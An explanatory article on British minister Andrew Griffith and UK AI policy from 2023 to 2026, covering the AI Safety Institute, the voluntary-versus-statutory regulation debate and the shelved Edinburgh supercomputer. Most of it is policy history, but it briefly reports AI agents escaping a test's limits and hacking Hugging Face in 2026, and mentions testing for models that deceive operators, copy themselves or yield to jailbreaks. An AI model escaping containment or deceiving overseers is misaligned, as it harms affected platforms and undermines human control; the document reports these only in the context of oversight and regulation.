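# Andrew Griffith on AI safety, regulation and computing power, 2023 to 2026

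## Griffith's role in the government's AI work after Bletchley

Andrew Griffith (born 1971) is a British Conservative politician who was Minister for Science, Research and Innovation for the last eight months of Rishi Sunak's government. He previously worked in company finance. He joined the broadcaster Sky as an analyst in 1999, rose to chief financial officer by 2008 and also became chief operating officer in 2016. From 2014 he also sat on the board of Just Eat, the food delivery company, which he chaired during a troubled period in 2017. He left both companies in July 2019 to advise Boris Johnson on business, and that December he entered Parliament as the member for Arundel and South Downs.

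In 2022 Boris Johnson put Griffith in charge of the Number 10 Policy Unit and then made him an exports minister. Griffith next held two Treasury posts, the longer as Economic Secretary, the minister who deals with the City of London. According to the government's biographical page, *Andrew Griffith MP*, he moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 13 November 2023 and left on 5 July 2024, the day after the Conservatives lost the general election. In opposition he shadowed the science department from 8 July to 5 November 2024, then business and trade until 31 August 2026, when he became shadow chancellor.

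In his first comments as science minister, Griffith said he hoped to use his experience as City minister to "unleash capital to support these exciting opportunities", Times Higher Education reported in *Andrew Griffith named new UK science minister* (2023).

### What Bletchley agreed, and which ministers spoke on AI

The government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, while Griffith was still at the Treasury. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state at DSIT, reported on it to the Commons on 9 November in a statement titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Griffith joined DSIT four days later.

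DSIT gave the details in a written statement of the same day, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which set out a first common understanding of the risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and committed the signatories to build shared evidence about them. Countries and leading companies also agreed a plan for testing frontier models before and after release. The wording gave both considerable discretion. Governments would develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published their safety policies around the summit. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science, South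 Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one. Attendees did not agree on which risks to prioritise.

Griffith had played no ministerial part at DSIT in the summit, and other ministers handled most of the follow-up. Donelan led the work. Viscount Camrose, who had joined the department in March 2023, was minister for AI and intellectual property. His duties included supporting the government's AI programme in the House of Lords, according to *The Viscount Camrose*, published by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Because Camrose sat in the Lords, Saqib Bhatti, the minister for tech and the digital economy, answered MPs. Bhatti's official list of responsibilities, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*, includes the AI programme in the Commons and the AI Safety Institute,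 the government body that tests advanced models.

Griffith outranked both Camrose and Bhatti, who were parliamentary under-secretaries, the lowest ministerial grade. But the listed duties of his post, *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Research and Innovation)*, do not include AI. He was responsible for university research, the space sector, life sciences, quantum technology, engineering biology, the Horizon Europe research programme, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that distributes most government research money. The listed duty closest to AI rules was "regulation of innovation", a general heading that included the Regulatory Horizon Council.

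Committee hearings followed the same pattern. Camrose appeared as minister for AI on 28 November 2023. According to UK Parliament's transcript, the committee's chair suggested to him that the government had moved during the year from stressing AI's opportunities towards stressing safety and risk. Donelan and her most senior official answered questions on AI from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December. Griffith appeared before MPs on 26 February 2024 for the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Science and Scotland* (2024).

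On 20 July 2026 a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the job of AI minister to cabinet level and gave it to Kanishka Narayan, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). Burnham also merged DSIT into a larger business department, according to Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business*.

### How the AI Safety Institute worked

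On the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The taskforce had spent four months assembling a team inside government that could assess frontier models, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on to chair the institute. The institute's first job was to set up ways of testing the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024, both before and after their release.

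Donelan presented the design to Parliament in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, carry out basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. For the testing, the department picked out four subjects:

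- whether a model could help someone do harm, for instance with a cyber-attack or a chemical or biological weapon
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- how well a model's safeguards stood up to people trying to break them
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help

The case for having the state do this was that the companies that built the best models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. The government said developers should not be "marking their own homework". Some tests also needed secret knowledge, about weapons for example, that only governments hold.

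The institute had no power to make a company hand over a model, however, and information-sharing was voluntary. The department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. The institute relied instead on goodwill. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all welcomed its launch, and companies at Bletchley had promised to let it test models before release. The design contained no penalty for a company that broke its word.

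Griffith was not in the institute's reporting line. When a peer asked how the institute would report to Parliament, Camrose replied on 9 May 2024 that it "reports directly to the Secretary of State". He said that she would update Parliament and that the institute would publish its findings where commercial confidentiality and national security allowed (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2024).

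### From the American agreement to Seoul

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' safety institutes. Donelan described it on 16 April in the written statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The institutes would develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, work together on technical research, look into exchanging staff, and share information as far as law and contracts allowed. On 17 April, in StreetGuide's *Topical Questions* (2024), a copy of the Commons record, she credited a "Bletchley effect" with bringing countries together on safe AI. Griffith also answered questions in that session. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), a collection of his Commons exchanges, lists his remarks on recyclable circuit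 boards, maths teaching and research into lung disease.

The institute began releasing its own work in May, when it made Inspect, its software for testing models, open source so that outside researchers could run their own assessments. A DSIT written answer on Parallel Parliament, from the week of the Seoul summit, listed Inspect and the scientific report promised at Bletchley, published on 17 May.

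That week Donelan also announced that the institute would open a San Francisco office in the summer to recruit in Silicon Valley and work more closely with the Americans. The London team then had just over 30 people, according to City AM's *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco*. The institute had just published results for five models. Several could complete simple cybersecurity challenges but struggled with harder ones, and some showed PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. None could carry out longer, more complex tasks without human supervision. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

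These were real results from a six-month-old body, but they did not show that the voluntary arrangement was working. All five models were already public, so testing them did not require developers to give access to unreleased models. The joint exercise in the American agreement was also to use a public model.

According to *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK and South Korea co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May. Governments there agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, and companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed commitments on developing AI safely. Donelan announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks, in a programme the UK's AI Safety Institute would lead in partnership with UKRI. Bhatti reported on the summit to the Commons on 23 May, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

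### What Griffith said about the institute and the summits

Griffith played very little part in the government's AI work after Bletchley. He answered for DSIT at five Commons question times, from 15 November 2023 to 22 May 2024, and never mentioned the AI Safety Institute in any of them. He mentioned the summits once, on 22 May, when Donelan, the secretary of state, was in Seoul and he answered the standard opening question about her responsibilities. He said Donelan was building on the lead that Britain had taken at Bletchley "to tackle the risks of artificial intelligence" (StreetGuide, *Topical Questions*, 2024). He went straight on to quantum technology, life sciences and telecoms, and finished with an attack on Labour.

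In the remark, he supported the government's policy but did not discuss which risks worried him, whether companies were cooperating or what the institute should do if they refused.

A few minutes later Matt Rodda, a Labour frontbencher, asked about that. He said that developers of frontier AI had refused to share information with the institute, "leaving it toothless", and called for binding regulation. Griffith was in the chamber and had just spoken for the whole department, but Bhatti took the question. Bhatti rejected the description, praised the Bletchley summit, said that "at some point we will legislate" and complained that Labour could not say what its own law would contain. He did not address Rodda's claim that companies were withholding information, and Griffith did not return to it. Bhatti's reply is not evidence of what Griffith thought.

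The department had divided up questions in this way for months. On 21 February 2024 the Conservative MP Luke Evans asked how the government was bringing more countries into its work on AI safety, and Bhatti answered, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). The division is even clearer in two written questions that MPs tabled on 23 April and DSIT answered on 26 April. Bhatti answered the one about whether ministers would attend the Seoul summit, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: South Korea* (2024). Griffith took the other, about new AI research hubs promised in the government's February policy paper on AI rules. He replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Research* (2024), that one of UKRI's research councils had put £86 million into the hubs, part of more than £300 million it had invested in AI research and training over 12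 months.

When Griffith did talk about AI, he treated it as something to fund and use. Two days into the job, he answered a question about young people's skills by pointing to scholarships and PhD places in AI and quantum technology. In a written answer on 29 January 2024, which Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2024) reproduces, he cited a £250 million investment in AI, quantum technology and engineering biology. On 22 May, shortly before his remark about Seoul, he told the Conservative MP Theresa Villiers of £15.5 million for AI radiotherapy in the health service, and said the technology located cancer cells two and a half times more quickly.

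His brief explains most of this silence. The institute reported to Donelan, and Bhatti was responsible for it in the Commons and Camrose in the Lords, so a science minister who offered his own views on it would have been speaking about his colleagues' work. But some of Griffith's own responsibilities also involved the institute. He oversaw UKRI, which was a partner in the £8.5 million grants. In March 2024 he also answered for the budget of the AI Research Resource, the publicly funded computing capacity for AI research, to which the institute had priority access, as Parallel Parliament's *ICT: Innovation* (2024) records. He could have said in these exchanges what he thought the institute was for, but he did not. His last question time as a minister was on the morning of 22 May, and Sunak called the general election that afternoon.

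### The renaming

Labour kept the AI Safety Institute after the change of government but renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. By then, Griffith was shadow business and trade secretary.

The change of emphasis had begun before Labour took office. DSIT's 2023 plan included both safety and security in the institute's scope, with weapons and cyber-attacks first among its testing subjects, and in May 2024 Hogarth was already describing "an emphasis on national security related risks". In a written statement of 24 February 2025, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle tied the institute's work to the government's plans for growth, arguing that the country could not have the benefits of AI without mitigating its risks. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired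 the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

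## Regulating AI without a new law

Griffith made his clearest statement on AI rules in November 2023, two weeks after joining DSIT, at a government investment summit at Hampton Court Palace. He said that "you need some regulation, some guardrails to make artificial intelligence investable at scale", according to City A.M.'s *Firmer AI rules could deliver investment boost, says science minister*. He also said that the amount of capital was "rarely the limiting factor" and that new technologies needed more "regulatory certainty".

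### How rules could attract investment

Griffith gave only the outline of this argument, but the steps can be filled in. An investor in an AI company relies on sales some years away. If nobody knows what rules will apply by then, the investor has to allow for a ban, an expensive redesign or a lawsuit. Suppose a product costs £10 million to develop and will earn £15 million if the company can sell it. With a 40% chance that a later rule keeps it off the market, the expected income falls to £9 million, which is less than the development cost, so the investor doesn't invest. If the rule is instead known in advance and costs £2 million to comply with, the product earns £13 million after that cost and the investment is worth making.

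The figures are invented, but they show how a rule can raise investment even though it costs money. The argument depends on the rule being definite enough for investors to stop worrying about the ban. Guidance that a regulator might not follow leaves much of that worry in place.

The argument also suits some technologies better than others. Griffith was talking about drones and clean aviation as well as AI. A company needs the aviation regulator's permission to run a drone delivery service, so without workable rules it has nothing to sell. Most AI software needs no such permission, so missing rules hurt an AI company less directly. Customers may not trust the product, or nobody may know who pays if it does harm. City A.M. reported no example from Griffith of an AI investment that fell through for lack of rules.

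### The policy Griffith inherited

Donelan had set out the government's policy in March 2023 in a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Companies had told ministers that the lack of AI rules covering all sectors caused "uncertainty and inconsistency" and could stifle innovation. Griffith was therefore repeating a worry that the government had already put in writing. Its answer was five principles for anyone developing or using AI:

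- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance, so that somebody answers for what a system does
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

The government planned for existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, and did not plan a new AI regulator. Regulators would look at what people used AI for, since a chatbot carries different risks when it gives medical advice than when it summarises an article. A central team would track risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators and check whether the framework was working. It would also support sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company can test a product under relaxed rules.

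The principles had no legal force. The government argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. It expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if regulators applied them well without one.

In February 2024, with Griffith now in the department, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the public consultation. It kept the non-statutory approach, gave regulators £10 million to build up their AI expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. It said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models only if it concluded that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that voluntary measures would not work across all the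 relevant companies, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. It would also need to be confident that a targeted law would not seriously damage innovation or competition.

The conditions were sensible but left almost everything to ministers' judgement. The government named no event, such as a company refusing to hand over a model, that would trigger a law. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. But in a passage quoted by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, it said that even "highly targeted" measures could miss the real risks or quickly go out of date if they came too soon. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells saw very little movement since the white paper and described the regulatory architecture as still "under construction".

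### An AI hiring tool under the five principles

Suppose a recruitment agency buys software that ranks job applications, and the software runs on a general-purpose model from an American developer. The software learned from past hiring decisions and ranks women lower for engineering jobs.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission could investigate the agency for discrimination, and a rejected applicant could take a claim to an employment tribunal. The Information Commissioner's Office could examine how the agency used applicants' personal data and whether a person had any real part in the decision. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate could look at the agency's conduct. The HR Director's *Government publishes white paper on its proposals for AI regulation* lists the inspectorate, the equality commission and the Health and Safety Executive among the bodies that the government expected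 to apply the principles. The Health and Safety Executive would have little role here unless an employer's use of AI endangered staff.

Equality and data protection law already covered the agency's use of the tool, and the regulators could have issued joint guidance on how to comply. But they did not have to, and two regulators could interpret "fairness" differently.

A larger gap was in the regulation of the model itself. If the bias came from the model, regulators would mostly be dealing with the agency that used it. The Information Commissioner's Office could ask the developer about personal data, but no regulator was responsible for testing a general-purpose model before release. In hiring, a regulator can at least step in afterwards and an applicant can win compensation. Acting afterwards is less reassuring when a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and no sector regulator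 had clear responsibility for that risk.

### Whether Griffith and Camrose disagreed

City A.M. reported Griffith's remarks alongside those of Camrose, the minister for AI, who had ruled out a law in the "short term" and told a conference the week before that premature regulation risked "stifling innovation". Griffith appeared to want rules that his fellow DSIT minister did not.

The two positions are consistent if Griffith used "regulation" to mean guidance from existing regulators and sandboxes, and there is good reason to think he did. He did not commit to an AI law in the interview, and he presented his remarks as an account of the government's strategy. On the same day, DSIT confirmed three new sandboxes, for drones, other aviation and self-piloting vessels. Ministers also used the word loosely. In April 2024 Donelan described the same non-statutory framework to MPs as "pro-regulation,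 pro-innovation", according to Parallel Parliament.

Their emphasis still differed, with Camrose warning about the cost of rules and Griffith talking about what investors gain from them. Griffith's argument can support a statute as well as a sandbox, and the Conservative peer Lord Holmes used it to support a statute. He introduced a private member's bill to regulate AI, and said that "right-size regulation" was good for innovators and investors, Fortune reported. Camrose did not give the bill the government's backing when he answered the Lords debate on 22 March 2024, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024).

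The non-statutory approach gave businesses some of the certainty Griffith wanted. A company selling a hiring tool, for example, knew that Parliament was not about to change the rules, and it could get advice on the laws that already applied. If it was admitted to a sandbox, it could also resolve its doubts about a particular product.

Ministers gave developers of frontier models much less certainty, telling them that a law would come eventually but not when or what it would contain. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the Financial Times reported in the months after the February response that officials had begun drafting obligations for the most sophisticated models. Labour was promising to legislate if it won the coming election. The government's five principles were not enforceable in court, and an investor would have learned little from them about the rules of 2027.

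### Labour's case for binding requirements

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Bird & Bird, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*), a much narrower law than one covering every use of AI. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then shadow science secretary, had said that a Labour government would replace voluntary promises with a statutory code requiring companies to share their test data. He again promised tighter rules at London Tech Week in June (Davies 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*).

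The argument for a legal duty is that sector regulators supervise the people who use AI, as in the hiring example, but a few companies make the most important decisions, about what to build and when to release it, before any user is involved. The AI Safety Institute could examine those companies' models only if they agreed. Voluntary access is also least reliable when it is most needed, because a company has the strongest reason to refuse a test that might delay a valuable product. A company that waits for the test may lose customers to a rival that does not, whereas a legal duty would impose the same delay on all of them.

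Such a law would also have addressed Griffith's own concern quite well, because the few companies it covered would have known their obligations and thousands of smaller ones would have known it did not apply to them.

The weakness of Labour's proposed legislation was that nobody outside government knew what it would require. Bird & Bird noted that neither the King's Speech of July 2024 nor its briefing notes explained the proposed requirements. Labour had not said whether it wanted a power to stop a model's release, which would be a much heavier intervention than requiring developers to share test results.

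### Griffith's questions and his objection

Griffith, by then shadow science secretary, put three written questions on the subject, dated 22 July 2024. He asked whether Kyle had discussed the merits of AI legislation with cabinet colleagues, whether Kyle had talked to European counterparts about the EU's AI Act, and what discussions Kyle had had with his American counterpart about expanding AI regulation. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Griffith* reproduces the questions and answers.

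DSIT answered the first question by saying it would introduce "targeted requirements on a handful of companies" after working with other departments and consulting the public. It answered the second and third by saying it recognised the need to engage with the EU, the United States and international bodies such as the G7. It did not say whether any of the conversations Griffith asked about had taken place.

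Griffith pressed the government on whether the cabinet had agreed, and on whether Britain would follow the EU or stay aligned with the United States. These questions do not reveal his own view, because an opposition spokesman would ask them whatever he thought.

Griffith (2024) accused Labour of planning "EU-style regulations on AI" in an article on the website ConservativeHome on 21 August. "All premature regulation will do is chill development," he wrote, and drive AI firms and executives abroad. He argued that copying the EU would bring Britain no benefit, because the EU's rules were too broad and lacked evidence-based classes of risk.

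Griffith's statement directly opposes Labour's plan, but parts of it are inaccurate. Labour was proposing duties for a handful of developers, and Bird & Bird described the EU Act's scope as "far broader". The comparison has some basis, since one part of the Act does place duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models. But most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, and Labour had not proposed to copy that. Griffith also wrote that EU countries had no AI sectors of their own, although the French company Mistral was already releasing large models. He wrote that the UK AI market was expected to be worth over £1 trillion in 2035, whereas Donelan's statement in February had put it at over $1 trillion (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

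In November 2023 Griffith told City A.M. that AI needed some regulation, but nine months later he was using Camrose's word, "premature". The two statements are compatible if he favoured guidance and opposed a statute. But in the article he did not mention regulatory certainty again, or explain how investors would get it without a law.

### What became of the promised law

Kyle said on 26 July 2024 that the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation". In a parliamentary written answer in January 2025, DSIT said it still intended to introduce binding requirements and that the law would put the AI Safety Institute on a permanent footing. The next month the UK followed the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, a decision that Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, linked to the government's search for economic growth.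 There was still no bill when Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September. That month a PoliticsHome opinion article, *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025), urged her to deliver it.

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

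That month the government did table a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would partly deliver what Labour had promised, though as an addition to a cyber security bill.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, then made the fullest case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The MPs wrote that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt a release. They wrote that voluntary cooperation had made the AI Security Institute's work possible but did not guarantee access to models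 before release. They also conceded that any British law would face a difficulty, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the best models, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

The institute's directors gave the prime minister a starker warning on 29 November, in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

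Burnham read out parts of the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. He said the independent experts might even work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* by Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who questioned him. He also credited Sunak with founding the institute. That evening his office published a follow-up letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

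Griffith announced no frontier AI bill. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing. His main plan was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His office also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but its summary of the bill covered data centres, IT providers and the reporting of attacks, and did not mention a power to test AI models.

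On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a new law. He told the BBC that no country could pass one on its own, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the UK would go on relying on oversight sector by sector. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

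Reynolds was defending a policy close to the one Griffith had served under. That helps the Conservative case, since Labour had promised the law but held back for its own reasons during more than two years in office. But Griffith had predicted that the law would make AI companies leave Britain, while Reynolds feared that it would lead American companies to withhold their best models from the country. Griffith's prediction remains untested because Labour never passed the law he was warning about.

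Labour's argument that voluntary promises leave a gap looks stronger than it did in 2024. The committee found that the gap remained, and the institute's directors had grown more worried about the harm that might result. Constantin noted that officials also feared the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. If that fear is justified, the access depends on companies' goodwill, as Labour had complained in opposition, and a badly designed law could leave the government knowing less about new models than it does now.

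Neither party has provided the certainty that Griffith asked for in 2023. The Conservatives said a law would come one day, and Labour promised one and then argued against it. In December 2026, a company deciding whether to develop a frontier model in Britain still could not know what legal duties it would face.

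## The cancelled supercomputer and AI computing funds

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised. These were an £800 million exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million of extra funding for the AI Research Resource, the public computers for AI research. DSIT said the previous government had promised the money but never budgeted for it, according to *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, the BBC article that first reported the decision. Griffith, then shadow science secretary, insisted that the projects had been part of a growing research budget.

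### What the money was for

An exascale computer can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Scientists use them to simulate things that are hard to test directly, such as the weather, new materials and the action of drugs. The University of Edinburgh expected its exascale computer to be 50 times faster than any computer then in the UK, and AI was only one of the planned uses.

Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, announced the funding in his March 2023 Budget, as part of about £900 million for an exascale computer and the AI Research Resource. In October the government named Edinburgh as the preferred site. According to UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, the agency planned to choose a supplier and install the first part in 2025, but delivery was "subject to full business case approval". A full business case is the document in which officials settle a project's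 cost and contract terms before ministers commit to it.

The AI Research Resource is a separate group of machines, with its first sites at Bristol and Cambridge. The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* reported that Labour kept £300 million of its funding because the money was already in place and DSIT had distributed it. Labour shelved another £500 million, which the Conservatives had added less than a year earlier. The Conservatives' promises had grown quickly. If the Edinburgh computer was always going to cost £800 million, Hunt's original £900 million left about £100 million for the AI Research Resource, and by 2024 the promised total was £800 million.

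The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million, separate from the £800 million, on a new wing to house its computer. It said it had built the wing under a city region deal, an investment agreement between governments and local bodies. EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, dates a new computer room under the same deal to December 2020, more than two years before Hunt's Budget. If that room is the £31 million wing, the university began building it well before anyone had promised it the computer.

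### The exchange of 2 September 2024

Griffith first responded on X that Labour had "lower ambitions" for the technology sector. He said the Conservatives had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion a year, and that both computing projects had benefited. In a further statement, he said that when Sunak called the election, officials had advised ministers that DSIT "was likely to underspend its budget" that year. He also called the decision a "terrible blow" and predicted that university research would suffer too if DSIT could not get money from the Treasury, according to Holyrood's *Scottish supercomputer project hit by £1.3bn UK Government budget cut*. By Kyle's account, the October Budget instead raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5% in real terms.

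Kyle and Griffith debated the cancellation in the Commons on 2 September (House of Commons, *Technology in Public Services*, 2024). Kyle spoke first. When David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked him why he had cut £1.3 billion, Kyle replied, "I cannot cut something that did not exist in the first place". He said a former prime minister and a former chancellor had each announced a scheme without allocating "a single penny" to it.

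Griffith then spoke for the opposition, repeating the claim about the underspend and pointing out that Edinburgh had already invested £30 million. He said the supercomputer was "fully costed" and that its cost over many years was what the NHS "burns through in three days".

Kyle asked whether it had been "fully funded too".

Kyle asked whether the project had funding, and Griffith said "Yes." He explained that UKRI, which was delivering the project, received nearly £9 billion a year and that this would have grown under the Conservative manifesto. Donelan had told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the computer was a priority. Griffith's explanation relied on UKRI's overall budget rather than funding specifically for the project.

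The Labour MP Dawn Butler then asked about a laboratory that had received over £1 billion and ended up for sale. Griffith said that independent research councils award such funding by competition, and that no minister could have overridden the process. The answer was reasonable, but it did not help his main argument, because UKRI distributes a large part of its budget through those councils and a minister could not treat the whole £9 billion as available for a computer.

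Returning to the Budget, Kyle said the promise had depended on a manifesto that nobody had yet written. He asked Griffith, as an accountant, why it was not irresponsible for a chancellor to commit money he had not allocated. Griffith replied that the three-yearly spending review was still incomplete, and that governments often make "declarations of intent" about future spending. He denied that the project depended on a growing budget, said there was "no question" that it would have gone ahead, and urged Kyle to "lock horns with the Treasury" to save it.

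This was much weaker than "Yes". It was roughly what Kyle had been describing, a declaration of intent made before a spending review was finished. Griffith also said that the Treasury had never loved the project, which makes it less certain that the Treasury would have paid.

### Announced, costed, allocated and spent

Much of the disagreement came from different meanings of "funded". A minister can announce a sum before anyone has worked out what the project will cost. Officials then estimate the cost, which for a large computer ends with the full business case. The money counts as allocated only when the project has its share of an approved budget, and it may not be spent for years after that.

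| Money | How far it had got by August 2024 |
|---|---|
| £800 million for the exascale computer | Announced, with a price; Griffith cited no budget line |
| £500 million extra for the AI Research Resource | Announced; Griffith cited no budget line |
| £300 million for the AI Research Resource | Allocated and distributed |
| £31 million for Edinburgh's new wing | Spent, under a separate deal |

Griffith's "fully costed" claim went further than the evidence. The computer had a price, but UKRI had made delivery conditional on a full business case, and he did not tell MPs that anyone had approved one. Kyle also overstated his case. In November he told peers that the whole £1.3 billion was "unfunded, uncosted" and that the Treasury had allocated no resource for it, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry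 session)* (2024). But in the same answer he put the computer at £800 million, so there was at least an estimate of its cost.

Donelan's letter is harder to classify. It was close to an allocation if she told UKRI to pay for the computer out of its existing budget, but another declaration of intent if she only said that the computer mattered. Griffith described the letter as communicating a priority, which fits the second reading, and did not quote it. Kyle told the peers that nobody had shown him "a single piece of paper" with DSIT's name at the top confirming the money. The letter was the obvious candidate for such a document, and Griffith had told Kyle about it two months earlier, but he had not said that it confirmed a sum.

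Evidence from outside the two parties mostly supports Kyle on whether the money had been allocated. In an undated statement on large computing projects, UKRI said that selected projects would "only proceed once funding has been identified". John Womersley, an adviser to Edinburgh who used to run one of UKRI's research councils, told Times Higher Education that people at the university "knew this wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead. Griffith had cited Edinburgh's confidence as a sign that the money was secure.

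But Kyle was wrong to say that nothing existed. Edinburgh had won a competition to host the computer and had a building for it, and UKRI was planning its installation. In September 2024 UKRI added a note to its statement saying that the exascale project was "paused, not cancelled", which implies that there was already a project to pause.

Kyle also told the peers that he had faced three choices: take the money from other parts of his budget, keep talking about an unfunded project, or try to find more money. The first was quite close to what Griffith said UKRI would have done. So Kyle could have kept the computer at the expense of other research, but decided against it. That choice of priorities was defensible, but Kyle obscured it by insisting that he "did not cut anything".

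### Checking Griffith's numbers

In the debate, Griffith put the cost of the supercomputer at £1.3 billion. That was the combined cost of both shelved schemes. The supercomputer accounted for £800 million, so he overstated its cost by more than 60%.

His NHS comparison also uses £1.3 billion instead of £800 million. Three days of NHS spending would come to £1.3 billion if the annual total were about £158 billion, which is roughly right for England. At that rate, £800 million is less than two days' spending. The correct figure would have helped his case by making the computer look cheaper, though a comparison with the NHS could not show that DSIT had the money.

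UKRI's budget of nearly £9 billion a year is a better comparison. The £800 million cost is about 9% of one year's budget. Spread over five years, it would be £160 million a year, or less than 2%, which makes Griffith's claim that UKRI could have absorbed it look plausible.

The Edinburgh computer would still have been a very large project by UKRI's standards, costing as much as ten average projects from its infrastructure fund. The Commons Public Accounts Committee heard in June 2026 that the fund had approved 30 projects at an expected cost of £2.4 billion, an average of £80 million each. Womersley regretted the cancellation but warned against putting too much into the most powerful machines, because many more research problems need a computer a tenth or a hundredth of the size.

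### The expected underspend

Griffith had started asking about underspends before the cancellation became public. In a written question dated 25 July 2024, he asked how much of DSIT's budget for the year was underspent on 24 May, two days after Sunak called the election. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, answered on 30 July without giving a figure. She said the department reported its spending to ministers every month and would publish audited accounts after the year ended (UK Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024).

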